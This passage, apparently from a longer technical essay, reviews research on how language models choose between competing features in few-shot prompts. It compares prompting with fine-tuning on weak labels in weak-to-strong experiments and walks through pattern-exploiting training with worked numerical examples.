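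Models can still follow shallow features. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted shortcuts in prompts and found that larger models were more likely to use them. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) found that models learned a link between a text's length and its label, and did so more strongly with more demonstrations. On one dataset, a difference of three tokens between the classes was enough. In these experiments, though, larger models were not consistently more prone to the bias. When examples fit both length and sentiment, GPT-3 mostly followed sentiment. It followed length much more often when the intended concept was harder, and on the sentence pairs davinci split almost evenly between length and implication.

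### Naming the feature

The most direct way to override a default is to say which feature matters. Tamkin and colleagues tested this with 720 prompts like the two above for each kind of instruction. They also gave the same prompts to people they hired online.

When the prompt didn't name the category, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected. Some of the models without instruction training did worse because they gave answers such as Z. People did better only on negation, which they picked out every time without being told to look for it. Only eight or nine of the 51 participants would have seen that task, but the chance of eight people all guessing right is less than 1%. The models showed no such preference, so a feature that stands out to people does not necessarily stand out to a model.

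When the instruction named the feature, people answered every prompt correctly on five of the six tasks, and text-davinci-002 and its successor text-davinci-003 came close. The human result is much less certain than the gap between models, because only 33 people took part and each answered one prompt, which makes five or six people per task. Davinci, with 175 billion parameters, did poorly even when the feature was named, as did the similarly large Jurassic-1 Jumbo and the smaller models with instruction training. In 2022 a model apparently needed both size and training on human feedback to make good use of a one-line instruction.

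### Adding an example that breaks the tie

An experimenter can also leave the instruction vague and add examples in which the features point to different labels. Tamkin and colleagues showed models up to 20 labelled sentences, always withholding the category from the instruction, and chose both features of each sentence at random. After the first sentence, each new one has an even chance of revealing which feature determines the label. By the fifth, only about one prompt in 16 is still ambiguous, and an ideal reasoner would make hardly any mistakes from then on.

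Every model fell well short of that. Text-davinci-002 did best and beat the 96 human participants, but Tamkin and colleagues warn against reading this as superhuman performance, since participants may have tired over 20 questions. The participants did about as well as Jurassic-1 Jumbo and curie, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters. Curie also beat davinci, which is about 26 times its size.

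Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned davinci on just 272 prompts from four of the tasks, and it then matched text-davinci-002 on the other two, so its earlier trouble was not a lack of the features. The same training had no effect when only one feature varied within each prompt, which left no tie to break. Using a tie-breaking example thus seems to be a separate skill, which a model can learn on one set of features and apply to another.

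A model with this skill may not be able to say which feature it is using. Tamkin and colleagues showed 20 examples to text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, then asked them what the withheld category was. The models sometimes answered correctly when the category was religious leaders or proper nouns, but they struggled with the other features, even on tasks they labeled very accurately. Asking these models what rule they were using would therefore have been a poor check on what they had learned.

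Sometimes one more example is enough to settle which feature a model follows. In a more practical test, text-davinci-002 had to write commands that create storage buckets on Amazon's cloud service for named people. Both demonstrations used Japanese names and the Japanese data region, so the model could infer either that every bucket belonged in that region or that the region depended on the person's name. For a name like Margaret Richards, it sometimes chose Japan and sometimes another region. It chose another region far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. After one more demonstration that paired a name of a given origin with the Japanese region, the model was nearly perfect on other names of that origin.

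### Comparing the three levers

Choosing answer words that imply a feature is a further option, which AmbiBench avoids by using X and Y throughout. Si and colleagues tested all three levers on the same data, separately, and tried to steer the models both towards each dataset's own label and towards its rivals:

- The instruction described the feature and explained what 1 and 0 meant.
- The answer words replaced the digits with pairs such as "positive" and "negative", or "short" and "long". For most of the rival features, a short question such as "Length?" came before the answer, so this lever partly named the feature as well.
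- The tie-breaking examples replaced eight of the 16 demonstrations. The other eight still fitted both features.

They also tried adding a stock explanation to each demonstration, for instance that a review ends with a period, so the answer is 0. The model then wrote its own explanation before it answered.

The first row below gives the average share of test inputs on which the model followed the target feature with no intervention. The other rows give the change in percentage points:

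| | davinci, towards the dataset's label | davinci, towards the rival | text-davinci-002, towards the dataset's label | text-davinci-002, towards the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 39.5 | 46.9 | 59.1 | 30.5 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +24.2 |
| Answer words | +11.9 | +15.6 | +7.1 | +24.4 |
| Eight tie-breaking examples | +12.9 | +18.6 | +9.4 | +21.1 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +14.3 | +6.9 | +33.8 |

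(The columns for the dataset's label leave out the reviews, where both models followed sentiment already.)

Instructions had almost no effect on the base model, which is consistent with AmbiBench. For text-davinci-002, one instruction or one pair of answer words had about as much effect as eight tie-breaking examples. This matters for weak labels because a tie-breaking example helps only if its label is right, and the restaurant supervisor usually mislabels tie-breaking reviews. An instruction or a change of answer words avoids that problem.

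### When the default resists

The averages conceal enormous differences between features. The next table shows text-davinci-002 under pressure to follow a rival. Each figure is the percentage of test inputs on which it still followed the dataset's own label, so a low number means that the lever worked:

| Rival feature | No intervention | Instruction | Answer words | Tie-breaking examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
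| Film or restaurant, against sentiment | 92 | 1 | <1 | <1 |
| Length, against sentiment | 99 | 81 | 28 | 76 |
| Final punctuation, against sentiment | 99 | 85 | 97 | 98 |
| Question word, against the answer | 80 | 84 | <1 | 69 |
| Negation, against implication | 65 | 37 | 66 | 65 |
| Shared words, against implication | 61 | 65 | 64 | 48 |

Si and colleagues conclude that the levers work best when the model has no strong preference or already prefers the target, and that they often fail against a strong default. In the top row, however, the model preferred sentiment to topic on 92% of reviews, and each lever on its own almost completely reversed that preference. The model's initial preference for sentiment over punctuation was only slightly stronger, yet the levers hardly changed it. So the strength of the default can't fully explain whether the levers work. Si and colleagues also observe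 that models are hard to steer towards features unrelated to meaning, such as length and shared words, under any condition, and suggest that shared words may be harder for models to recognize.

The punctuation result is hard to square with Bayesian updating over a fixed list of concepts. Suppose the model treats each rule as right 95% of the time. Each label that fits punctuation and contradicts sentiment then provides ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 nats of evidence for punctuation, and eight of them provide about 24 nats. That should overturn prior odds of ten billion to one, but the model moved by about one percentage point. Either its prior was even more extreme, or final punctuation was barely on its list of concepts, in which case no number of labels would have helped much. The labels may also have had little effect on the model in general. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and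 colleagues, 2022) reports that replacing labels at random barely hurt accuracy in 12 models of that period.

Punctuation was a poor test of answer words, because the pair was "period" for a period and "other" for an exclamation mark, and "other" barely suggests an exclamation mark. The answer words "be" and "do" were much stronger hints. The question itself begins with a form of one of them, so the model could get the answer almost by copying. They raised the share of test inputs on which the model followed the question word from 20% to nearly 100%, although an instruction to follow it had slightly lowered that share. Explanations raised the punctuation score from 1% to 49.5%, but a model that had stopped following sentiment and always gave the same answer would score about the same.

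For a supervisor who labels reviews by ambiance, the row on topic is the most relevant, since topic and ambiance both concern what a review is about. It suggests that an instruction can easily move a capable model between sentiment and a competing feature of this kind. An instruction that names the intended concept should therefore help, but a careless choice of answer words could move the model just as far toward the wrong one.

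### Instructions and examples in newer models

Recent experiments show how newer models deal with ties and conflicting evidence. They use other tasks, so they don't show what a 2026 model would do with Si and colleagues' reviews.

When a model knows a task well, a few unambiguous examples can be enough for it to follow the right rule. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) studied Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, as it turned verbs into the past tense. Verbs such as "put" don't change, so demonstrations that use them also fit the rule "copy the word". With seven such verbs among ten demonstrations, the model still got 95% right. Inside the network, information first moved from the ambiguous demonstrations to the three unambiguous ones, which then passed the correct task to the point where the model answers. The effect of each demonstration therefore depended on the others in the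 prompt.

Other models are more influenced by a nearby example. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested 17 models on prompts where copying an answer from an example conflicted with following the prompt's rule. About a third preferred the copied answer, a few showed no clear preference, and the rest preferred the answer that followed the rule. This last group was also more accurate. Developers run into the same sensitivity by accident. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an ambiguously worded Russian question about how long crows incubate their eggs. The model answered with the number of eggs when given no demonstrations, the breeding season when given one, and the incubation time when given two.

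Strong defaults also persist in small models. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) documents failures when these models are told to depart from the usual aim of a familiar task. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) found that eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters never learned from a few examples to use answer words with their meanings reversed.

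*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) comes closest to measuring instructions and examples on a common scale. In its experiments, Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol sorted messages according to a rule, given some sorted examples and in some cases a note about the rule. A note's value was the number of examples that would have reduced the model's error by the same amount. When the models could reason before answering, this value was within two examples of what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would get from the same note, with one exception. The exception was a specific note given with four examples, which was worth 14.8 examples to the ideal reasoner and 26.1 to GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol used the note about as well as the ideal reasoner did, but it learned little from examples after the first 16, so it needed more of them to match the note.

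A further test gave the note only an even chance of being right. An ideal reasoner would adjust its trust in the note according to how well the sorted messages fitted it. A cruder strategy would give the note half the weight until the messages ruled it out. Where the two strategies made noticeably different predictions, Haiku 5.5 was closer to the ideal on 90% of messages after two demonstrations and 99% after four. GPT-6 Sol's figures were 77% and 87% with a little reasoning, but 45% in both cases with none. The log-odds equation may therefore describe a recent model well when it reasons first, but badly when it answers at once. Si and colleagues' classifier answered at once by taking the likelier label, except where the prompts included explanations.

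A default measured by prompting may not carry over to training. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared prompting and fine-tuning on formal languages, which are sets of strings generated by exact grammar rules. Prompted and fine-tuned models had similar leanings when examples were few, but their leanings became less similar as both learned the language better from more examples. The prompted models were also more sensitive to which tokens the language used, even when the grammar was the same.

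## Zero-shot and few-shot prompting compared with training on weak labels

Someone with a strong model and a set of weak labels can train the model on the labels, put a few of them in a prompt as examples, or prompt the model without any. Performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the trained model with its weak supervisor and with a strong model trained on correct labels, so it doesn't measure whether training works better than prompting.

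In the invented restaurant test, the supervisor scored 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 84%, which made the PGR 0.5. Suppose the same large model, before any training, scores 78% on the prompt "Was this diner satisfied?" Substituting this score for the student's in the formula gives (78 − 60) / (84 − 60) = 0.75, although the prompt used no labels. The student's PGR is still 0.5, but the model scores six points lower after training on the weak labels than it did when prompted. If the prompt had scored 55% instead, the student's 72% would mean that the model had gained something from the labels that it did not get from the prompt.

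Burns and colleagues worry that PGR might be high in their own results because the strong model's knowledge is easy to elicit, in which case a simple prompt would be enough.

### Prompting and training on seven tasks

Burns and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven of their 22 language tasks, using base models from the GPT-4 family (models with no instruction training). In four of the tasks, the model judges whether a proposed answer to a question is right. The other three concern ethics, such as whether an excuse is valid. For each task, they wrote a short instruction that describes the input and tells the model to respond with 1 or 0. The 5-shot prompts add five labelled examples to this instruction.

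"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" fine-tunes students on weak labels in two ways. Naive fine-tuning trains the student to match the weak labels. The confidence loss adds a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradict the weak labels. On the full set of 22 tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%.

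Averaged over the seven tasks, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Labels used | Smaller students | Largest students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | None | Poor | Far better |
| 5-shot prompt, correct labels | Five | Poor | Competitive with fine-tuning on correct labels on many tasks |
| 5-shot prompt, weak labels | Five | Worse than naive fine-tuning | As good as naive fine-tuning, or better |
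| Naive fine-tuning, weak labels | About half of each dataset | Better than 5-shot prompting | Matched or beaten by 5-shot prompting |
| Confidence loss, weak labels | About half of each dataset | Sometimes slightly worse than naive fine-tuning | Generally the best use of weak labels |

With the largest students, prompting with five weak labels worked as well as naive fine-tuning on half a dataset of them. This supports the worry about PGR, at least for these tasks and for naive fine-tuning. Training with the confidence loss still did better than few-shot prompting, so training on weak labels was still useful.

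Few-shot prompts with weak labels did worse than the same prompts with correct labels, and better supervisors produced better results. The labels in the prompt therefore affected the results, even though the instruction already specified the task. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, about five prompts in six will contain at least one wrong label among their five examples.

The prompted and fine-tuned students differed in more than whether their weights were changed. Burns and colleagues wrote instructions for the prompting experiments that described the intended concept, while the fine-tuned students probably had to work it out from the labels. The prompted students also saw far fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Either difference could explain why prompting did so well. These differences hardly matter for choosing a method, but they do matter for deciding whether changing the weights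 is itself better or worse than prompting.

### When training makes a chess player worse

The harm from training is clearer on chess puzzles from the website Lichess, where the model must find the best next move. GPT-4's pretraining data contains chess games written as lists of moves, so Burns and colleagues wrote each puzzle as the list of moves that led to the position. A pretrained model can then attempt the puzzle by continuing the list, with no instruction or examples.

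Accuracy on this zero-shot test rose with model size. The students then trained on a weaker model's answers to 50,000 puzzles. Some students with much weaker supervisors ended up scoring lower than a model of the same size scored zero-shot, without this training. PGR can't show that these students got worse at chess. It was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, which suggests only that the students had learned little.

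Correct labels can also fail to help if they cover only part of the task. In a related experiment, models trained on correct answers to easy puzzles improved on the test set as a whole, but on hard puzzles (those with a Lichess Elo rating of 2,000 or more) they did about as well as the zero-shot model or slightly worse.

Somerstep and colleagues propose that a student model should perform better than it did before training. This standard is stricter than requiring the student to outperform its supervisor, and some student models fail it in practice.

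### What examples supply besides correct labels

A few-shot prompt shows a model more than which label goes with which input. Min and colleagues distinguish four things that the examples supply:

- the pairing of each input with its label
- the kind of text that the inputs are
- the set of possible labels
- the format, in which a label follows each input

They then changed these separately. They counted 12 models because they used each of six networks, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, in two ways. In the direct method, the network predicts a label from the input. In the channel method, it scores how probable the input is given each label.

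Min and colleagues found that replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones lowered performance by zero to five points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions, with 16 examples in each prompt. A random label in a two-class task is right half the time, so they also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. With these prompts, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J lost nearly ten points on classification but still did better than with no examples.

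Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Inputs from an unrelated source reduced them by 3 to 16 points in most of the models compared. Using random English words as labels lowered the direct models' scores by 5 to 16 points but made little difference to the channel models. A model could apparently get much of what it needed from how the examples looked, then label the test input using what it had learned in pretraining.

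This result is encouraging for weak labels, which are right more often than random ones. If it held generally, a prompt with weak labels would work nearly as well as one with correct labels, and the drop that Burns and colleagues saw would be surprising.

### Tasks and models for which the labels matter

Incorrect labels in a prompt's examples can reduce a model's accuracy. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier experiment on label correctness, using 17 classification datasets with GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX, and fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels. On average, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point drop in correct labels. At that rate, examples from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time would lower the student's accuracy by about nine points compared with correct examples.

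The rate varied widely by task. It was 0.815 on one hate speech dataset and slightly negative on some others, where wrong labels did no harm. A low rate isn't always a sign of robustness, because on the tasks where the labels mattered least, the models usually struggled even with correct examples. Including such tasks in an average makes labels seem less important than they are on tasks the model can do.

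Yoo and colleagues also found that a longer prompt with more detail about the task made accuracy depend less on correct labels, without reducing accuracy. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, the added detail strengthens the prior, so the labels have less influence.

Flipped labels are a harder test than random ones because they follow a consistent rule. If every positive review is labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive", the examples fit the reverse of the intended rule. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models 16 examples per class and flipped a growing share of the labels. They scored answers against the correct labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would score well below 50%.

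Small models hardly changed their answers when labels were flipped. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, the instruction-trained version of GPT-3 from the earlier experiments, fell from 90.3% with no flipped labels to 22.5% with all of them flipped, where a complete reversal would have given 9.7%. The original GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, dropped no further than chance. A later study, *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024), used 16 examples in each prompt and likewise found that flipped labels affected larger models more, in both base and chat models. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that flipped labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse.

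Instruction training can make a model more resistant to flipped labels in its prompt. Google's base PaLM models scored as low as 31% with flipped labels, while the instruction-trained versions never fell below chance. Instruction training doesn't always prevent the problem, since text-davinci-002 also had it and still followed flipped labels.

Newer small models show a mixture of these effects. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.5% over Krishna Kumar's eight datasets with no examples, 79.3% with eight correct examples, and 52.8% when the labels were flipped. On one sentiment dataset the score fell from 92.5% to 47.4%, which is close to chance, so the model no longer followed sentiment reliably but had not learned the reverse rule. On a dataset of question pairs that may or may not be duplicates, however, accuracy rose from 40.6% with no examples to 71.6% with flipped ones, presumably because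 the examples conveyed the format and the kind of question involved even though every label was wrong.

Size can't be the whole explanation. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) scored models against the flipped labels instead of the correct ones. All of its models learned the reversed tasks, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. Some use a different architecture from ordinary language models, and the tasks differ from Krishna Kumar's.

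### Recognizing a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They distinguish two things that a model can do with examples:

- **Task recognition** means identifying a familiar task from the look of the inputs and labels, then doing it as the model already knows how. It doesn't depend on correct labels.
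- **Task learning** means picking up which label goes with which input from the examples themselves.

They measured task recognition by giving models natural prompts with random labels. To measure task learning, they removed the instruction and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, so the models had to infer each label's meaning from the examples. They ran both tests on 16 datasets, with models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

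Even the smallest models scored above chance with random labels, but their accuracy barely changed with model size or the number of examples, whereas accuracy with arbitrary labels rose with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with natural, correct ones. But a small model given eight examples did almost as well with random labels as with correct ones.

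The earlier studies disagree partly because they tested different sizes of model and prompt. Min and colleagues ran most of their experiments with 16 examples on models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, which rely mostly on task recognition in that setting. Wei and colleagues used twice as many examples on two-class tasks and included much larger models. The balance between task recognition and task learning can also change within one model. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models did worse at in-context learning when the competition was stronger.

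The same distinction helps explain the results on weak labels. In the seven-task comparison, the instruction already identifies the task, so a strong student needs little help recognizing it. If the student can also learn from how inputs are paired with labels, correct labels should improve its accuracy and wrong labels should reduce that improvement. A large student may still do well with weak labels because it starts with more knowledge.

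This account is worrying when a supervisor's mistakes follow a simple rule, because larger models may be more likely to copy those mistakes from a prompt. A model that can follow a reversed sentiment rule can presumably also learn to label text by whether it mentions ambiance, and larger models are better at following such rules. Burns and colleagues found the opposite trend in training, where larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Both trends can hold if small models' mistakes follow no simple rule, because a large model's skill at picking up rules would then do little to help it reproduce them.

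"Learning" may also be too strong a word. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could be matching the labels to a concept it already has, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition. If so, weak labels in a prompt change which existing concept the model uses, as Xie and colleagues' theory describes.

Few-shot prompts can also mislead a model when every example has the same label, a problem that has little to do with whether each label is right. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six small base models eight examples with the same label, such as "cat", then tested them on descriptions of dogs. Accuracy fell to 12% or less, compared with 51–86% when the examples included both labels. Qwen3-8B scored 42% with seven "cat" examples out of eight and 0% with all eight. The test sets were small, and dog descriptions are the hardest case for a model that keeps answering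 "cat". In one Llama model, the word predictions in the middle layers were right almost every time, but later layers replaced them with "cat".

If an experimenter draws five examples at random from a balanced two-class task, all five will have the same label about once in 16 draws. If the supervisor gives 80% of inputs the same label, this happens in about a third of draws. Even a supervisor whose labels are fairly accurate can therefore produce bad prompts if it favors one class. The experimenter can easily avoid this by balancing the weak labels in the prompt, which doesn't require knowing the correct labels.

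### Tasks the model may have seen before

The seven tasks help explain why Burns and colleagues conjecture that familiar benchmarks inflate the results of prompting more than those of training. One task consists of simple science questions, and similar questions are common on the web. A prompt should work especially well when it resembles text in the model's training data. A future model might gain abilities by other means, such as trial and error, that no text in its training data displays. Those abilities could be harder to bring out with a prompt.

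This objection concerns what the benchmarks predict about such models. The familiarity is still a real advantage for anyone who wants to classify restaurant reviews today.

Burns and colleagues ran one experiment without this kind of leakage, on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier, and the students were two DINO models, which learned from images without any labels. Nobody can prompt a DINO model to name what is in a picture. Simple classifiers trained on the students' internal features gave these results:

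| Student | Supervisor | Student with weak labels | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Training on weak labels can thus recover a good part of the gap even when the model has never seen the task. Since prompting was impossible, the experiment doesn't test the conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than training. Chess is an intermediate case. The pretraining games came from players rated 1,800 or higher, who didn't always make the best move, but continuing the list of moves was still a strong baseline.

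*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) includes a case closer to the conjecture. The task was to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators scored about 60% on the test, while a model with good supervision reached 80%, so the human labels were weak. On the 48 examples meant for the prompt, the annotators were right only 53.8% of the time. Prompts with these labels failed to bring out the model's full ability, and so did zero-shot prompts to commercial chat models. One would expect this if abilities beyond the human level are harder to elicit by prompting, though near-random labels would also handicap training.

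There are also concepts that no general prompt can elicit. Wen and colleagues constructed pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, then asked Llama 3 70B only to judge which was better. Without external labels, the model did no better than chance. It surely has the concept of the sun, but nothing in the question indicated that the sun mattered. Eliciting a preference like this one requires either labels or a more specific instruction.

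### How correct labels get into a prompt

Even a zero-shot result depends on correct labels if a researcher tries many prompts, checks each one against those labels and reports the best. The experiment assumes that nobody has these labels.

Choosing a prompt adds little information, but that information can be decisive. Choosing one prompt out of 32 conveys at most five bits, as much as five correct yes-or-no labels. In the restaurant example, one bit is enough to choose between an instruction about satisfaction and one about ambiance, the choice that the weak labels get wrong.

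Choosing the prompt with the best score can also make it look better than it is. Suppose 20 prompts are all truly 70% accurate, and a researcher tests each on 100 examples. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 79% by luck. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) presents a theoretical result that a prompt's performance on a sample carries over to new cases if the sample has many more examples than the prompt has tokens. Theorists usually prove such results for trained models, so proving one for prompts suggests that choosing a prompt by its score is itself a form of learning from labels.

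Choosing the prompt that agrees most often with the weak labels can select the wrong question. The invented supervisor's labels fit mention of ambiance better than satisfaction, so this method would select the question about ambiance. EleutherAI used weak labels in a similar way, to decide when to stop training. A safer method is to write the instruction from a description of the task and not tune it, or to tune it on other tasks that have correct labels.

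The same objection applies to training methods. Burns and colleagues say they checked students against correct labels many times while developing their methods, although they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of these checks. Their confidence loss also treats exactly half of the student's answers in each batch as positive, which suits their datasets because they had balanced the classes. They report that balancing usually made little difference but helped significantly in a few cases. A one-sentence instruction for each task seems like modest help by comparison.

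Developers train chat models on large amounts of human feedback, so a chat model's zero-shot answer may depend on thousands of labels for similar tasks. A chat model is therefore a poor test of what a model learns from pretraining alone, though it is still a useful practical baseline. The seven-task comparison avoids this problem by using base models.

### Whether the ranking holds for newer models

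It is unclear whether five weak labels in a prompt would still rival naive fine-tuning with 2026 models. Wen and colleagues provide a partial update by testing base versions of Llama 3 on three tasks: checking solutions to arithmetic problems, recognizing true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. They used the 8-billion-parameter model for arithmetic and the 70-billion-parameter model for the others.

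Zero-shot accuracy was often no better than chance, even with a carefully optimized prompt that makes a base model behave like an assistant. So a prompt alone can fail to bring out a large model's knowledge, even if the model was released after GPT-4. Correct labels brought out much more of that knowledge, as did labels the model generated itself. The self-labelling procedure starts with about eight randomly labelled examples because the model scored near chance without any. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that even randomly labelled examples help a model perform a task.

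In these results, zero-shot prompting of base models did much worse than using good labels, but the results don't settle how few-shot prompting with weak labels compares with training on them. Wen and colleagues treat many-shot prompting and fine-tuning as two versions of the same baseline, and their weak labels come from people, not smaller models. On the helpfulness task, where each training pair had a label from only one person, the model did worse with those labels than with its own. Other prompted baselines have also been low, such as the 58% that Mallen and Belrose (2024) got from few-shot prompting.

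The comparison may differ for instruction-trained models. In the earlier sorting experiments, GPT-6 Sol used a written note about a rule nearly as well as an ideal reasoner when it reasoned first. A prompt that names the intended concept should therefore be a stronger baseline for GPT-6 Sol than for the base models in either study, although the sorting experiments involved no training on weak labels.

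Longer prompts also make few-shot prompting more like training on weak labels. Burns and colleagues used five examples, while Wen and colleagues fitted up to 160 into a prompt. Five weak labels that each favor a rival concept by 0.30 nats total 1.5 nats, which a clear instruction can easily outweigh. With 160 such labels, the total is 48 nats, more than three times the amount needed to cancel an instruction that makes the intended concept a million times likelier. If a model did weigh the labels this way, few-shot prompting with a long prompt would offer much less protection against a supervisor's habits, even though the model's weights never changed.

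## Fine-tuning on classification written as text completion

Developers can keep using a prompt during fine-tuning. They can write each training review as a sentence with a gap, treat the word the model predicts for the gap as its answer, and use the review's label to adjust the weights behind that prediction. Training then starts from what the model could already do with the prompt, which might help it retain the intended concept when the labels are weak.

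Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, turned this idea into a procedure called pattern-exploiting training (PET). They motivate it with two reviews whose labels fit both a rule about the kind of food and a rule about mentions of price. As in AmbiBench, a short description of the task can show which rule is meant when the labels alone can't.

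### One review, step by step

PET needs a pattern and a verbalizer. A pattern turns the input into text with exactly one gap. For predicting the star ratings of Yelp restaurant reviews, one of Schick and Schütze's four patterns adds "All in all, it was ___." after the review. The verbalizer maps each class to an answer word, from "terrible" for one star to "great" for five.

The model is RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that learned by filling in hidden words. It gives every word in its vocabulary a score for the gap. PET keeps only the scores of the answer words and turns them into class probabilities with a softmax:

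q(class | review) = exp(score of its word) / Σ exp(score of each answer word)

The table works the lobster review through with invented scores:

| Stars | Answer word | Score before training | Probability | Average score after training | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | terrible | 3.0 | 52% | 3.0 | 30% |
| 2 | bad | 2.0 | 19% | 3.4 | 37% |
| 3 | okay | 2.0 | 19% | 1.8 | 17% |
| 4 | good | 1.0 | 7% | 0.6 | 9% |
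| 5 | great | 0.0 | 3% | 0.0 | 7% |

Before any training, this model already predicts that the review is negative. If the review is labelled correctly, with two stars, the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.19 ≈ 1.65, and training lowers it by raising the score of "bad" relative to the other words. A supervisor that gives high ratings to any review that mentions decor might label this one five stars, which would make the loss about 3.65.

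Without a large set of correct labels to check against, nobody knows which pattern works best, so Schick and Schütze train separate copies of the model for each pattern. Each copy is also trained on ordinary word prediction on unlabelled reviews, with a very small weight in the loss, so that it doesn't forget what it learned in pretraining. This extra training helped a great deal with 10 labelled examples, but with more examples it mattered less and sometimes did harm.

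The trained copies then label a large pool of unlabelled reviews together. If the lobster review were in that pool, PET would average the copies' scores for it, divide the averages by a temperature of 2 and apply the softmax again. The division makes the result less certain, so "bad" gets 37% in the table instead of 51%. The resulting percentages are a soft label, which records how strongly the copies favour each class.

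In the last step, a fresh copy of the pretrained model, with an ordinary classification head, trains on the soft labels. Its inputs contain no patterns, so the wording of the patterns affects it only through the labels that the prompted copies produced.

PET can weight each pattern by its accuracy on the labelled set, measured before training. With weak labels, this has the same drawback as choosing a prompt by its agreement with those labels. Equal weights avoid the problem and were nearly as accurate with 10 labelled Yelp reviews, at 52.7% compared with 52.9% for the accuracy-based weights.

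### What a new classification head lacks

On Yelp, where guessing gives 20%, PET did far better than an ordinary head when labels were scarce:

| Labelled reviews | Ordinary head | PET |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1% | 52.9% |
| 50 | 44.8% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 53.0% | 61.9% |
| 1,000 | 63.0% | 64.8% |

PET also had the unlabelled reviews, so its comparison with the ordinary classification head isn't quite fair. But with 10 labels, even the worst single pattern reached 39.6% without the final labelling and retraining. The ordinary head also still scored lower than PET after extra pretraining on Yelp text.

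The two kinds of classifier do the same arithmetic. Each gives class *l* a vector of weights *w_l* and scores it by the product *w_l·h*, where *h* is the list of numbers with which the model represents the input. An ordinary head starts with random vectors. The answer-word classifier uses the vectors with which the model already predicts "terrible", "great" and so on. Their first updates differ because training pushes *h* in the direction opposite to

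Σ (q_l − y_l) w_l

where *y_l* is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With only the two answer words "great" and "terrible", this push always lies along the difference between their vectors. The first label therefore moves the review's representation along a line that already separates praise from complaint. With random vectors the direction is arbitrary, and the head has to find a useful one while the rest of the model is already changing.

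An untrained head also gives plausible and implausible labels nearly the same loss. With five classes and scores near zero, its loss on the lobster review is ln 5 ≈ 1.61 whether the label is two stars or five. The prompted model in the table has a loss 2 nats higher for the five-star label than for the two-star one.

Unfortunately, a label also has more effect on training when the model gives it a low probability. Take the 100 invented reviews from the beginning, where 16 weak labels are wrong about sentiment, and suppose a prompted model starts by giving the right class 90% on every review. Each label's effect is proportional to the probability the model gives the other class, which is 0.1 for a correct label and 0.9 for a wrong one. The 84 correct labels then have a total effect of 8.4, and the 16 wrong ones have a total effect of 14.4. A new classification head starts at 50% on every review,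 so the totals are 42 and 8.

Most of what the prompted model can still learn from these labels is the supervisor's habit. It starts with the right concept, whereas the new head starts with neither the concept nor the habit and could easily learn to detect mentions of ambiance, which would match 96 of the labels. But the prompted model's advantage comes only from its starting point, and long training on the same labels can erode it.

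OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments used a head with two outputs, whose weights began as copies of the model's weights for the tokens "0" and "1". These starting weights aren't random, but neither digit is a natural continuation of a restaurant review without instructions, and nothing in the review indicates which digit means "satisfied". If the prompt said to answer 1 for a satisfied diner, the same head would start as a zero-shot classifier. OpenAI describes such instructions only for its prompting experiments.

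The head for predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer started with even less useful information, since its single output was initialized with the weights of an arbitrary token. Students on that task usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, but the task differs from the others in so many ways that this is little evidence about the head's effect. OpenAI also tried training the head alone before training the whole model, which should prevent an untrained head from damaging the pretrained features, but this did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning.

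### How many labels the prompt replaces

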